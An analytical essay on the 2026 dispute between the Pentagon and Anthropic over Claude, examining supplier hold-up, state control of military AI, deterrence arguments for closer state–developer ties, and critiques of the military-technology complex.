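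Suppose that a model is worth 150 to a military force over the life of a contract, and that several suppliers offer equally good models for 50 each. The force picks one and expects to gain 100. It trains its staff on the model, writes software around it and has it cleared for secret networks. Leaving would now cost 60. If the force switches, it ends up with

150 − 50 − 60 = 40

If the buyer stays and the supplier raises the price to P, the buyer is left with 150 − P. Staying is at least as good as leaving if P is 110 or less. The supplier can therefore charge up to 60 more than it could have at the start, which equals the cost of leaving.

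The supplier can also take some or all of the 60 as conditions on use. If it rules out uses worth 20 to the force, it can still raise the price by another 40, but if it rules out uses worth 70, the force would leave. By this logic, the Pentagon's decision to remove Claude suggests that it valued freedom from such conditions at more than the cost of switching, though it may also have wanted to make an example of Anthropic.

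The supplier can raise its price by at most 60, and may get less because it loses a customer if the talks fail. If the two sides split the difference evenly, the price rises by 30. This limit applies only if an equally good rival is ready. Without a rival, the supplier could demand up to 100, which is all that the force gains from the model. In February 2026 the Pentagon was closer to having no alternative on its classified networks, where Claude was the only model of its kind.

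Klein, Crawford and Alchian thought that firms escape hold-up either by signing long contracts or by buying their suppliers. Their best-known example was General Motors, which bought the car-body maker Fisher Body in 1926 after Fisher had, they argued, exploited a long contract. Ronald Coase and others later disputed this history, and the case is now weak support for the theory, though the theory's logic does not depend on it.

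The theory fits the 2026 dispute less neatly than Michael's complaint implies. Hold-up normally means making new demands after the other side has invested, but Anthropic's two limits were there from the start, and it was the Pentagon that wanted to change the terms. Anthropic had by then made its own investments in the relationship, so one could equally describe the Pentagon as holding up Anthropic. Michael's side can reasonably answer that a condition may become more burdensome as the uses of a model change. A ban on autonomous weapons matters little while staff use a model to summarise documents, but much more once the same model is a candidate for missile defence.

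### Keeping the decision in state hands

Wei and Shu wrote *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) in response to the dispute that March. They define decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep control over six elements of any decision that AI supports. They think keeping a human "in the loop" is too weak a safeguard, because the person with the final say may still be choosing from options that a supplier's model has already narrowed. The table lists their six elements alongside the facts about Claude that emerged from the litigation and press reports.

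| Element | What the state should control | The position with Claude in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | The military decided, apart from Anthropic's two limits |
| Routing | Which model or reviewer handles each task | Little choice on classified networks, which had only Claude |
| Version | When to replace, keep or restore a model | The Pentagon approved each version, but only Anthropic could train the next |
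| Constraint | What the system refuses, and when a case goes to a superior | Divided, since Anthropic trained the model and wrote the usage policy |
| Audit | The logs and records that a later review needs | Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and the Pentagon could not fully inspect the model |
| Action | Final approval, especially for lethal force | The military decided, and Anthropic could not intervene |

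On this reading, the Pentagon already had firm control of action and most of policy. Its control was weakest over routing and constraint. A second supplier would fix the routing problem, but constraint is harder to fix because a developer's training choices remain in the model wherever it is used.

Wei and Shu also list five ways a supplier can shape military choices without formal authority. It can build refusals into the model or its terms of service, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found when Claude declined some of its prompts. It can release an update that changes how the model behaves. It can suspend, delay or reprice access, and even the possibility of this affects bargaining. It can know things about the model that the user does not, so the user cannot work out why the model refused or altered an answer. Finally, staff may get used to what the dominant model does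 easily, until military practice resembles the supplier's rules. None of these requires bad intent, and the last may be the hardest to prevent, since no contract clause would stop it.

Their remedy is to treat models as replaceable parts inside a state-owned software layer. This layer receives each task, records where the data came from and chooses a model. The model returns its analysis in a standard format and never issues a command. The layer checks the result against the state's own rules and sends difficult cases to a more senior reviewer. An authorised person then decides, and the layer logs each step. Because every model's output follows the same format, the military can replace one model without rebuilding everything that relies on it. A buyer can test for this before signing by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

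In the illustrative case, suppose building such a layer costs 10 and reduces the cost of leaving from 60 to 15. The most the supplier can extract falls by 45, so the layer could be a good investment even if the force never changes supplier. The layer would also make the supplier easier to replace, which would weaken the restraint described in the previous section.

The paper is conceptual. Wei and Shu built no system and ran no tests, and they do not measure how much performance a military would lose by forcing different models into one format. They present the design as a public version of their own "Energetic Paradigm" but keep the methods behind it secret, so nobody else can check whether those methods work. A state-owned layer also cannot remove a refusal that a developer has trained into a model. It can only send the task to another model, which helps if that model is capable and will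 accept the task.

Kamien (2026), in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*, argues that in American command platforms, such as Palantir's, contractors own the definitions that turn data into a "threat" or a "ready" unit. He imagines a platform whose warning threshold suits one adversary. When a different adversary starts to move its forces, an experienced analyst recognises the preparations but the system shows no warning, and because the definitions are proprietary, she cannot show her commander where it went wrong. The law requires major defence programmes to use open interfaces, but these only govern how systems exchange data, and vendors still decide what the data means. Kamien wants a military board to approve the definitions and log every change to them. He discloses that he runs a company that sells intelligence and wargaming products to national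 security clients. If he is right, the Pentagon could replace Claude with four other models and still depend on a contractor's definitions.

Robert Dees (2026), a retired major general, argued in *A retired general’s warning* that the state should control the models themselves. He complained that the Pentagon buys access to AI but does not control it, which gives a few unaccountable firms "effective veto power". He proposed that the government invest in open models that it and its closest allies can inspect, modify and run without a company's permission. The government might develop them itself, work with trusted research institutions or commission them for defence. He also warned that China can already adapt open models such as DeepSeek for military use without such restrictions.

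An open model would prevent a supplier from withdrawing the model or imposing unwanted updates, because the military would hold its own copy, but someone would still have to train a successor at great expense. Dees wrote that the United States builds its own ships and designs its own weapons, but private companies do most of that work under government contract. His comparison arguably supports Wei and Shu better than it supports him, since the navy controls its ships without owning the shipyards that build them.

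### Whether the buyer can simply go elsewhere

The main objection to this view is that a supplier has no veto if the customer can leave. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had never disputed the Pentagon's right to choose its contractors. It said the ordinary ways to drop one are to end a contract for convenience, negotiate a subcontractor's removal or decline to make further awards. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a handover. On this argument, Anthropic claimed only the right to decide what it would sell, and the Pentagon remained free to use another supplier's model for everything Anthropic had refused to support.

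The reply is that the freedom to leave a supplier is of little use until a replacement is ready. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that he had many other vendors, but Michael later described the Pentagon as "single-threaded on this one vendor at the time" and said that Hegseth needed time to bring in others. Michael's version is more convincing, because a buyer has good reason to exaggerate its alternatives during a negotiation. Fortune (2026) cited a report that removing Claude could take months, and the military kept using it in the war with Iran after Trump had ordered it out. The reply lost force as the year went on, and by September 90 per cent of the classified workload had moved off Anthropic's models, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

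Having other suppliers also helps only if they will do what the first would not. The Google and OpenAI employees who signed the open letter wanted their companies to refuse the same two uses. If their leaders had agreed, the Pentagon could have switched suppliers and faced the same limits. Michael's policy guards against this as well as against a breakdown. According to Ma, he said on the March podcast that he wanted every developer, on "all the same exact terms", because he needed redundancy.

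## The view that deterrence requires a closer union of state and developers

Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon against losing any one of them, but developers remain outside vendors that may not want the work. Some people in industry and policy think this arrangement is too risky for a country. They believe that rivals keep the peace when they face military power they cannot match, that AI will soon supply much of this power, and that a country can keep a clear lead only if its developers and government work closely together.

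Palantir made this case in a 22-point manifesto published in April 2026 and drawn from *The Technological Republic*, a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska. According to *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Karp and Zamiska argue that the atomic age is ending and that the next era of deterrence will rest on AI. They say Silicon Valley owes the country a "moral debt" because a partnership with government made the software industry possible, and they expect rivals to build AI weapons without pausing for "theatrical debates". China can already draw on its private firms for military work, which supporters of this view see as a reason for the United States to work closely with its own. Palantir sells software to armed forces and would profit if others agreed, but its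 argument still deserves an answer.

### How a lead might deter

Deterrence depends on what a rival expects. Suppose a rival is considering an attack on a neighbour that the leading state protects. Success would be worth V to the rival, failure would cost it L, and leaving things alone is worth 0. If it puts its chance of success at q, attacking is worth qV − (1 − q)L, so it holds back if

q < L / (V + L)

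Suppose a rival would gain 60 (V) from a successful attack and lose 40 (L) from a failed one. Attacking is then worthwhile only if it rates its chance of success above 40 per cent. At 50 per cent, it expects to gain 10 and attacks. If new AI systems in the defending forces cut that estimate to 30 per cent, it expects to lose 10 and holds back.

Deterrence depends only on the rival's estimate of what the defending forces can do, so a capability the rival does not know about cannot deter it. A model that only serves businesses cannot deter it either, however good the model is, because it does not change what those forces can do. Supporters of this view therefore think a country wastes its best models if they stay outside its armed forces.

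The deterrence argument does not determine how close the union has to be. Proposals range from better contracts to a single national project, and most leave some details open, so the table lists the arrangement each one implies.

| Form | Who would own the models | Who would decide on their use | How the developer would earn money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts designed to attract firms | The developer, with rights in any military version open to negotiation | The military, within the agreed terms | Fees for a prototype, then for wider use |
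| Shared facilities and security | The developer | The developer for civilian uses, the military for its own | Ordinary sales, perhaps with state help on security or advance orders |
| Allied public-private partnership | The partnership, which might license copies | Mainly the US government, after consulting allies and companies | A share of the commercial returns |
| Single national project | The state, or a joint venture under its direction | The government's chain of command | Public money first, civilian products later |

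### Contracts that firms would want

In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023), a US military lawyer, studied why AI firms take or avoid Pentagon work. He found 370 American firms whose products might have a defence use and invited their managers to take an online survey. He received 111 complete responses and then interviewed 15 of the respondents at length.

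About 76 per cent of respondents had a positive opinion of the Pentagon as a customer, and only 8 per cent had a negative one. They disliked its contracts much more. Some 88 per cent agreed at least somewhat that competing for a Pentagon contract was slower and harder than competing for a commercial one, and 79 per cent that carrying one out cost more. Fewer than 5 per cent found the process simple. Ethical objections seemed to matter less, since 65 per cent were comfortable with the Pentagon using their product for lethal purposes, 11 per cent were not, and the rest were neutral.

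Bowne concluded that the Pentagon should make more use of "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside most federal purchasing rules. In a standard contract, the agency specifies what it wants and most clauses come from a rulebook. Under an other transaction agreement, the agency describes a problem, firms propose solutions, and the two sides negotiate terms, including who owns the intellectual property. A successful prototype can lead to a production contract without a new competition. Under his "optimal buyer theory," the Pentagon is one customer among many and has to compete for sellers by being flexible, quick and easy to talk to.

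These results are weak evidence about frontier developers. Bowne could not draw a random sample, about 84 per cent of the firms were small businesses, and about three-quarters had already performed a Pentagon contract. The respondents knew that he worked for the department, and he thought this had almost certainly affected how comfortable they were discussing it. He finished the work before armed forces began buying large language models in earnest. Still, 83 per cent of respondents rated the freedom to negotiate intellectual property as very or extremely important. If developers feel similarly about limits on use, putting every developer on identical terms, as Michael wants, would make the Pentagon a less attractive customer. But OpenAI's quick agreement in February 2026 suggests that a large developer may accept terms it would not have chosen.

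### Shared facilities and security

A lead does not last long if a rival can copy it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (the Chinese Communist Party has access to them) and that the stakes are too high to let this continue.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that companies are unlikely to secure their models on their own. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of security for AI models. Belfield wrote that no company had yet reached the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs, and that only the top two would stop a determined state. At those levels, staff might have to disclose their finances and drug use, ask permission to attend conferences abroad, and work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. Research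 would slow and some people would leave. Belfield therefore expects companies to accept such rules only if the government also imposes them on competitors and helps to pay for or provide the security measures.

Under this arrangement the developers would keep their models and most of their freedom. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* calls a new Manhattan Project infeasible and proposes instead that the government act as a security partner, as in the programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. The government could also pay developers in a similar way to the vaccine manufacturers, which received orders for doses before the vaccines were approved and kept their products. A modest version of the arrangement may be coming, since Lawfare, a website on law and national security, described reports in 2026 of a planned executive order to help AI laboratories share information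 with government cybersecurity programmes.

Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* draws a comparison with 1940, when President Roosevelt armed the country by working with Detroit's car makers instead of nationalising them. The comparison makes wartime partnership sound gentler than it was. In 1944, for example, soldiers took over the offices of the retailer Montgomery Ward during a labour dispute.

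### An allied partnership

Belfield's main proposal is a joint project between the US government, its democratic allies and leading companies. It is the last of four institutions that he thinks could grow out of one another over years or decades.

1. Each country would require companies to notify it before very large training runs, assess the risks, secure their models and share the results of safety tests.
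2. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would harmonise these national rules and check compliance.
3. Countries that make advanced AI chips would refuse to sell them to states outside the agency's system.
4. The allied partnership would train the most capable models itself.

The partnership would begin with a pilot. Its members would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a computing cluster in the United States under American security, and train one frontier model. If the pilot went well, they would pay for a larger cluster, and repeat this every year or two. Eventually the partnership would get the newest chips first, and perhaps exclusively. Private developers could then join it, build smaller models, or adapt the ones it licensed. Nobody would have to ban them from building frontier models, but a lack of chips might restrict them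 almost as much.

The US government would probably make the final decisions, because a vote could end in deadlock or go against it. Allies would contribute money and things the United States lacks, including Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese factories, and could withdraw them if they objected strongly enough. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay different amounts for different degrees of access. He acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

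Belfield also ranked private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project came first on five, including safety and peacefulness, second on security and last on feasibility. A purely national project came first on security but last on peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse. These rankings are his own judgements rather than measurements. But even though he wants a clear Western lead as much as anyone in this camp, he thinks a country pursuing it alone would endanger peace more than private companies would.

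### A single national project

The best-known argument for a closer union is *IV. The Project*, an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series Situational Awareness. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily. He thought this could happen without nationalisation. The companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing does, or form a joint venture with the state, and sell civilian products once the danger had passed.

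Aschenbrenner argued that no private company could withstand Chinese espionage, and that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He also thought that competing companies would rush, whereas a single project with a secure lead could use some of that lead to improve safety, for example by delaying a training run for three months after a worrying test result. By December 2026 the developers had not merged, though his deadline had not yet passed.

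In November 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation, according to *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get* (Berg and Ho, 2025). The paper estimates that a national project could bring forward the growth in computing power used for training by about two years. An essay in Lawfare puts the cost of both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme at about 0.4 per cent of national income a year, or $100 billion today. It argues that Apollo is the better model because it was a public, civilian programme with many uses, and because leadership in AI will not come from a single weapon.

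Belfield doubts that outright nationalisation will happen. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions, taking them without payment would bring lawsuits, and the government has little recent experience running anything similar. The government would also need the researchers to stay and work willingly.

By 2026 public ownership of AI developers was more widely discussed, but mostly for reasons that had little to do with deterrence. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that the president was considering shares in the leading developers, and that one proposal would have OpenAI donate shares to a public wealth fund. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take AI away from "oligarchs". Constantin (2026), in *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*, reported Karp's prediction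 that full nationalisation would be the mainstream position on the left within two years. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes all such plans and observes that every major technological revolution has prompted similar calls. These plans would not necessarily strengthen deterrence, because a state could own half of a developer's shares without its armed forces using any of the developer's models.

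### Whether a merger would remove a needed check

Anthropic publicly refused the government's terms, which a developer inside a government project could not do. Belfield accepts that centralising the work would concentrate power, perhaps reducing four leading projects to one, and that a government could use a national project against its own democracy.

Aschenbrenner replied that constitutions, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI laboratories failed their first test. He was probably referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. He added that nobody tries to control the government's nuclear weapons by giving private companies nuclear weapons of their own. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse,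 2025) takes a more practical approach and proposes seven safety features for a project under direct government control.

Aschenbrenner is right that a company's board is a poor substitute for a constitution. But courts act only when somebody brings a case, and much of what the public knows about the 2026 dispute came out because a separate company had reason to sue. Officers can refuse an illegal order only if it needs people to carry it out, which capable AI may make less common. The old institutions also did little to supervise the Manhattan Project. Belfield recounts that officials hid its funding from Congress, the cabinet and the vice-president. His own answer is that allies and investors would demand information before they paid. That would preserve some outside scrutiny, although allies might care more about their access to the models than about how the US government used them on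 Americans.

The objection is much weaker against looser forms of union. A developer with a flexible contract, or with government guards at its data centre, can still refuse a term and go to court, though it may be more hesitant to do so once it depends on the state for protection.

### Whether a rival would wait

In the earlier example, a rival with a 30 per cent chance of success held back because attacking was worth −10 and peace was worth 0. Peace may be worth less than 0 to a state that is falling behind. Suppose it believes there is a chance r that the leading state will later use its advantage to force concessions worth −25 to it, and that attacking now would prevent this. Waiting is then worth −25r, so attacking becomes the better choice once r is above 40 per cent. A growing lead makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it may also raise r.

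Belfield argues that a state that cannot win the race can accept American dominance, negotiate, or turn to coercion, which might range from sanctions and sabotage of the leader's AI project to threats of military strikes. Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat deters only if the other side believes it will be safe when it complies. The leading state therefore also needs to give its rivals some reassurance.

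The allied partnership is partly an attempt to provide this. Belfield argues that a president could not easily prepare a surprise attack if allies and companies had to know about each large training run. The partnership could tell rivals when a run would start and how much computing power it would use, and show them edited safety results. It might eventually accept inspections. Belfield also expects control of advanced chips to leave rivals too far behind to race, which would relieve the leading side of pressure to cut corners.

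The reassurance is fairly weak if Washington keeps the final decision. The same plan would also deny China the chips it needs to catch up, which is a large part of what China would fear. Tight security makes reassurance harder too. Belfield himself blames secrecy for some of the Cold War's false alarms, including the American belief in a "missile gap", which encouraged arms racing.

The nearest precedent is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, as clear a lead as any modern state has had. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States or Western Europe in those years, though it was exhausted by war and had other reasons not to. It did blockade West Berlin, and it raced to build its own bomb with help from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner hoped that better security would prevent similar spying, and that the United States would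 use its lead to set up a non-proliferation regime and "if necessary, enforce" it. A rival that believed him would have to assign r a fairly high value.

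## The view that the relationship drives arms racing and weakens public control

Critics of a closer union between the state and AI developers ask who gains when officials believe the foreign threat is large, while supporters take that threat as given and ask how to meet it. In the critics' view, developers get money and light regulation from the relationship and the Pentagon gets bigger budgets and new weapons, while everyone else faces a faster arms race and has less say over how their armed forces fight.

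In his 1961 farewell address, President Eisenhower accepted that the United States needed a permanent arms industry, but told his listeners to "guard against the acquisition of unwarranted influence" by what he named the military-industrial complex. Salisbury (2024), in *Beyond the Iron Triangle*, found that later writers mostly used the phrase as an accusation and seldom defined it. Many pictured a rigid triangle of military, government and industry. She adds universities, treats the complex as a changing system, and identifies three kinds of tie within it: power, money and the "revolving door" of people changing jobs.

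Salisbury argues that nobody designed this system, and she cites its waste and inefficiency as evidence. Harm can come from people who each pursue an ordinary interest, so the critics do not need to show a conspiracy. Their case could hold even if every executive involved sincerely feared China.

### Firms with a reason to stress foreign threats

A company that sells to the armed forces tends to earn more when they feel endangered. Suppose a system costs 30 and would prevent a loss of 100 if a rival attacked. The state should buy it if the chance of an attack is above 30 per cent, but the seller profits from the sale whatever the chance is, so the state should give little weight to its advice to buy. If the true chance is 20 per cent and the state buys anyway, the rival may arm in response, which could raise the chance to 35 per cent. The purchase would then seem justified even though it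 had helped to raise the risk.

Critics often cite Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) recounts that he opened a 2024 manifesto by declaring that the country was in a "state of undeclared emergency", and that a book he co-wrote in 2026 discusses whether World War III has already started. He wants the Pentagon to buy faster and under fewer rules, which would help Palantir. He may still be right about China, as people with a financial interest often are, but officials have good reason to want a second opinion from someone without one.

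The industry also spends money on politics. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists examined nine AI companies that had recent awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned large stakes in firms that did. Their spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Donations from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose by about 60 per cent between 2022 and 2024, though some of that rise may reflect a presidential election year. The older arms makers still spend far more. The spending shows that the AI companies want influence, but it does not prove that they changed any particular decision.

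### Officials who move between the two sides

Several senior officials came from firms that sell to the Pentagon or invest in its suppliers. Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, co-founded a private equity firm with large holdings in defence contractors. Army Under Secretary Michael Obadal, who oversees the Army's purchasing strategy, came from Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. In 2025 the Army commissioned Sankar and three executives with backgrounds at Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as reserve lieutenant colonels to advise it on AI.

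There are some safeguards. Obadal promised to give up his remaining Anduril stock and stay out of most decisions affecting the company, and the Army says the four reservists have no part in its contracts. In *The Business of Military AI*, a study for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, Toh and Ayoub (2026) argue that the reservists' advice could still lead the Army to use more of what their companies sell. Keeping an official away from one company's contracts does not stop him from favouring the whole industry's view of what the military needs. But if the Pentagon barred everyone with industry experience, it would have few people left who understand frontier models.

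### The follow-on imperative

A supplier can also influence purchases by needing work. Kurth (1972), in *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement*, called this the follow-on imperative. When a large production line nears the end of one programme, the Pentagon tends to give it another, often for a similar weapon, because otherwise the line would close and its skilled workers would disperse. In the 1960s, for example, Lockheed's plant in Georgia went from building the C-141 transport aircraft to building the larger C-5A. Kurth also described a bail-out imperative for the government to support a weapons maker in financial trouble.

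Buying a new aircraft partly to keep a production line open can be sensible for the state. Suppose the aircraft costs 40 but is worth only 25 to the armed forces. If the line closes, reopening it in a war would cost 60, and the state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it will need to. Keeping the line open therefore saves an expected 18, which raises the value of the purchase to 43. A rival sees only the new aircraft, and may build one of its own in response.

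Kurth (1984), in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, compared strategic, bureaucratic, democratic and economic explanations of the main weapons decisions under Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon. The two imperatives explained many of these decisions, but they did not easily explain the decision to put several independently targeted warheads on one missile, for which strategic and bureaucratic motives seemed more plausible. This gap is serious because those missiles were arguably the most destabilising weapons of the period. One missile could destroy several of the enemy's, which increased the temptation to strike first. Kurth concluded that no single theory was enough. *The Many Lines of Defense*, an article in the Journal of Global Security Studies, similarly rejects the idea that a unified complex dictates what the United States buys. It describes a shifting balance between companies, the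 armed services and legislators.

The imperative fits frontier developers poorly at present. They train new models for commercial customers whether or not the Pentagon orders one, and the Pentagon wants each new model mainly because the old one has fallen behind. The imperative fits Palantir and Anduril better because they rely more on defence work. Project Maven began as a pilot and is now a permanent programme with its own budget line. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029, almost three times what it budgeted in 2024.

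Since 2016, the "other transaction" agreements that Bowne favoured have made this kind of continuation easier, because a successful prototype can go straight into production. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, such production awards rose from $1.2 billion in fiscal 2021 to $2.2 billion in fiscal 2024. These contracts are only a partial parallel to Kurth's imperative, because they extend a product that worked, whereas the imperative concerns a new product ordered partly to save a factory. The imperative would apply more closely if a developer ran short of money while the armed forces depended on its model.

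### How knowledge leaves government

A government that contracts out a task may lose the people who could judge whether a contractor is doing it well. Mullins (2025), in *The Myths of the Last Supper*, gives an example from Fort Eustis, a base in Virginia. In 1982 a Northrop company won the contract to run the base's food, laundry, transport, supply and maintenance services with a bid $13.9 million below the estimate for government staff. But the contract reimbursed the company's costs, and the work cost $600,000 more than government staff would have. By then the base had lost those staff and could not compete for the next contract.

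The Pentagon's acquisition workforce, which manages its purchases, shrank by half between 1989 and 1999. It grew by 21 per cent between 2001 and 2015, but contract commitments grew by 43 per cent, so each official had more to oversee. The effect on AI oversight was visible by 2022, when the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office reviewed its guidelines for responsible AI. Toh and Ayoub report that contractors had left out even basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the Pentagon, lacking the staff and tools to check, relied on them to monitor themselves.

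Technology executives explain the problem differently. In 1993 the deputy defense secretary, William Perry, told industry leaders at a Pentagon dinner, later nicknamed the Last Supper, that shrinking budgets could not support them all. Sankar blames the mergers that followed for cutting the military off from commercial innovation, and he proposes less regulation. Mullins, who advised the deputy secretary of defense under President Biden, replies that the industry was already consolidating in the 1980s and that the Clinton administration also tried reducing regulation. A 1994 law cut requirements for commercial companies and gave preference to commercial products, yet the Pentagon still struggles to buy new technology quickly.

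Mullins acknowledges several possible reasons why the reforms disappointed, including that they did not go far enough. She puts more weight on the loss of skilled staff. The workforce figures are consistent with that explanation but do not rule out Sankar's.

Toh and Mullins describe AI as the latest stage in a decades-long transfer of military technology to private companies. They argue that it may be the most consequential stage, because commercial models now affect decisions about whom to strike and how many civilians might die. They want the government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its own AI infrastructure, starting with the data systems that models learn from and process. They accept that this would be inefficient at first and cost money upfront.

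### What the military spends and what the public can see

Much of the critics' evidence on AI comes from the Brennan Center study by Toh and Ayoub, which combined procurement data and other public records with interviews of AI and defence experts. They focused on the uses most likely to harm civilians, such as choosing targets and guiding drones, and estimated that such programmes could cost more than $75 billion.

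That figure combines forecasts with contract ceilings, so it overstates what the Pentagon has spent. It includes an Army agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion, of which the study lists only $71 million as committed, and a contract worth up to $22 billion for Microsoft to make augmented-reality headsets for soldiers. The Army had spent about $1.5 billion on the headsets by 2023, when a congressman disclosed that most soldiers who tried them had reported at least one physical impairment. The Army has since given the project to Anduril.

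The study's growth figures are firmer, but they cover defence technology companies, not frontier developers. Between fiscal 2016 and 2025, Anduril's defence revenue typically grew by 143 per cent a year and Palantir's by 54 per cent. Each earned a little over $900 million from defence in 2025, compared with $76 billion for Lockheed Martin, so the older arms makers still dominate the budget.

Toh and Ayoub give more attention to secrecy. The law professor Ashley Deeks has described military AI as a "double black box", meaning a system that is hard to understand inside an institution that is hard to see into. Toh and Ayoub add a third box, the private contract. Public databases contain little information about what a contract is for or whether the supplier delivered, and companies can invoke trade secrecy to withhold the rest. Meanwhile, Hegseth has halved the staff of the office that oversees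 testing of major weapons.

Their proposals are mostly for Congress and the executive:

- expand independent testing, and write safeguards on military AI into law
- forbid agencies to buy personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect
- limit the "urgent military need" exemption, which lets an autonomous weapon skip senior review, to genuine emergencies
- require suppliers to certify their costs on contracts above $750,000, where the threshold is now $10 million
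- give Congress its own technical experts, and tighten the rules on campaign money and lobbying

Most of these would improve public control whether or not AI firms cause arms races. The study contains much less about how other countries react to American purchases, so it provides stronger support for the critics' claim about public control than for their claim about arms racing.

### How this differs from the Pentagon's complaint

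Emil Michael and these critics both object to the military's dependence on a few companies and blame earlier officials for letting it develop. But Michael wants the armed forces to be free to do anything the law allows, while the critics think that the law allows too much and that the public has too little information to object.

If the Pentagon could switch within a day between five interchangeable developers that all allowed any lawful use, that would largely resolve Michael's complaint. It would do little to address the critics' concerns, because agencies could still buy Americans' location data without a warrant, and five companies would benefit from a larger military AI budget. A statute banning such purchases would please the critics but narrow the uses that Michael could call lawful.

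The critics do not simply side with Anthropic either. Toh and Mullins write that whatever one thinks of the company's two limits, the dispute showed how much influence Silicon Valley has over the conduct of war. They would prefer elected institutions to set such limits. The Pentagon's supporters say they would too, but the two sides disagree about what should happen until those institutions act.

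Rebuilding the state's own capacity would not automatically bring public control, so the critics' plan also needs the oversight measures. Government engineers could build a targeting system as secretly as Palantir could. Public ownership would not remove the incentive to seek new programmes either, since government laboratories also need work for their staff. The Soviet Union designed and built its weapons in state enterprises and still engaged in an arms race.

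### Whether defence income is large enough to matter

One objection is that the leading developers earn too little from the military for it to affect their behaviour. Lauren Dailey, a former procurement specialist at the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, said in 2021 that the Pentagon was "not even an important minority buyer" in a place like Silicon Valley. A company that earns so little from the military can afford to leave, as Google did in 2018.

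Critics reply that military demand, though still small, may be changing the industry. Venture capital investment in defence technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025. Reason's *The Pentagon is eating Silicon Valley* (2026) objects on free-market grounds that military money is drawing technology companies away from consumers and back towards government contracts. Google dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons in 2025, and in spring 2026 it and OpenAI agreed to supply AI for classified networks despite protests from their employees.

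The stronger reply is that a developer can profit from talk of foreign threats without selling anything to the Pentagon, because the same talk discourages regulation of its civilian products. Ayoub told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that leading AI companies present "too much regulation as a national security liability". In August 2025 a group that included OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman set up a political fund to oppose candidates who might slow the deployment of AI. Lighter regulation could easily be worth more than a $200 million contract to a company with a large commercial business.

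This reply helps the critics less than it first appears to. If developers stress the Chinese threat mainly to avoid regulation, ending their relationship with the military would leave much of their motive in place.

### Whether commercial supply is cheaper and better

The other objection is that companies supply technology better and more cheaply than the state could. Toh and Mullins partly concede this, saying that buying commercial technology can save money when the government does it well. But Mullins (2026) argues in *What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About National Security* that defence lacks the competition that keeps ordinary prices down, because there is one dominant buyer and entry is expensive. The new firms are also consolidating, as the old ones did. Anduril has bought nine companies since 2017, and Palantir has bought seven since 2013.

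Calling a product commercial does not guarantee a market price. Suppliers of commercial items do not have to certify their costs, on the theory that sales to other customers keep the price fair. Toh and Ayoub report that Honeywell doubled the price of the Chinook helicopter's engine after officials classed it as commercial. The Pentagon has applied the same exemption to Maven licences, although the military version needs features that few civilian customers would want.

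These replies are stronger for helicopter engines and laundry than for frontier models. Suppose a model costs 5,000 to develop and the military accounts for 1 per cent of its use, so its fair share of the cost is 50. Even if the developer charges four times that, the military pays 200, far less than the 5,000 it would cost to build an equal model alone. But if the government spent 20 on engineers who could judge the product and bargain the price down to 100, it would save 80 overall and learn where the model fails. On these numbers, the state should keep buying the model and hire the engineers. Mullins similarly recommends more acquisition officers, engineers and product managers, and a regular process for deciding what to build and what to buy.

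## Who depends more on whom for compute, models and money

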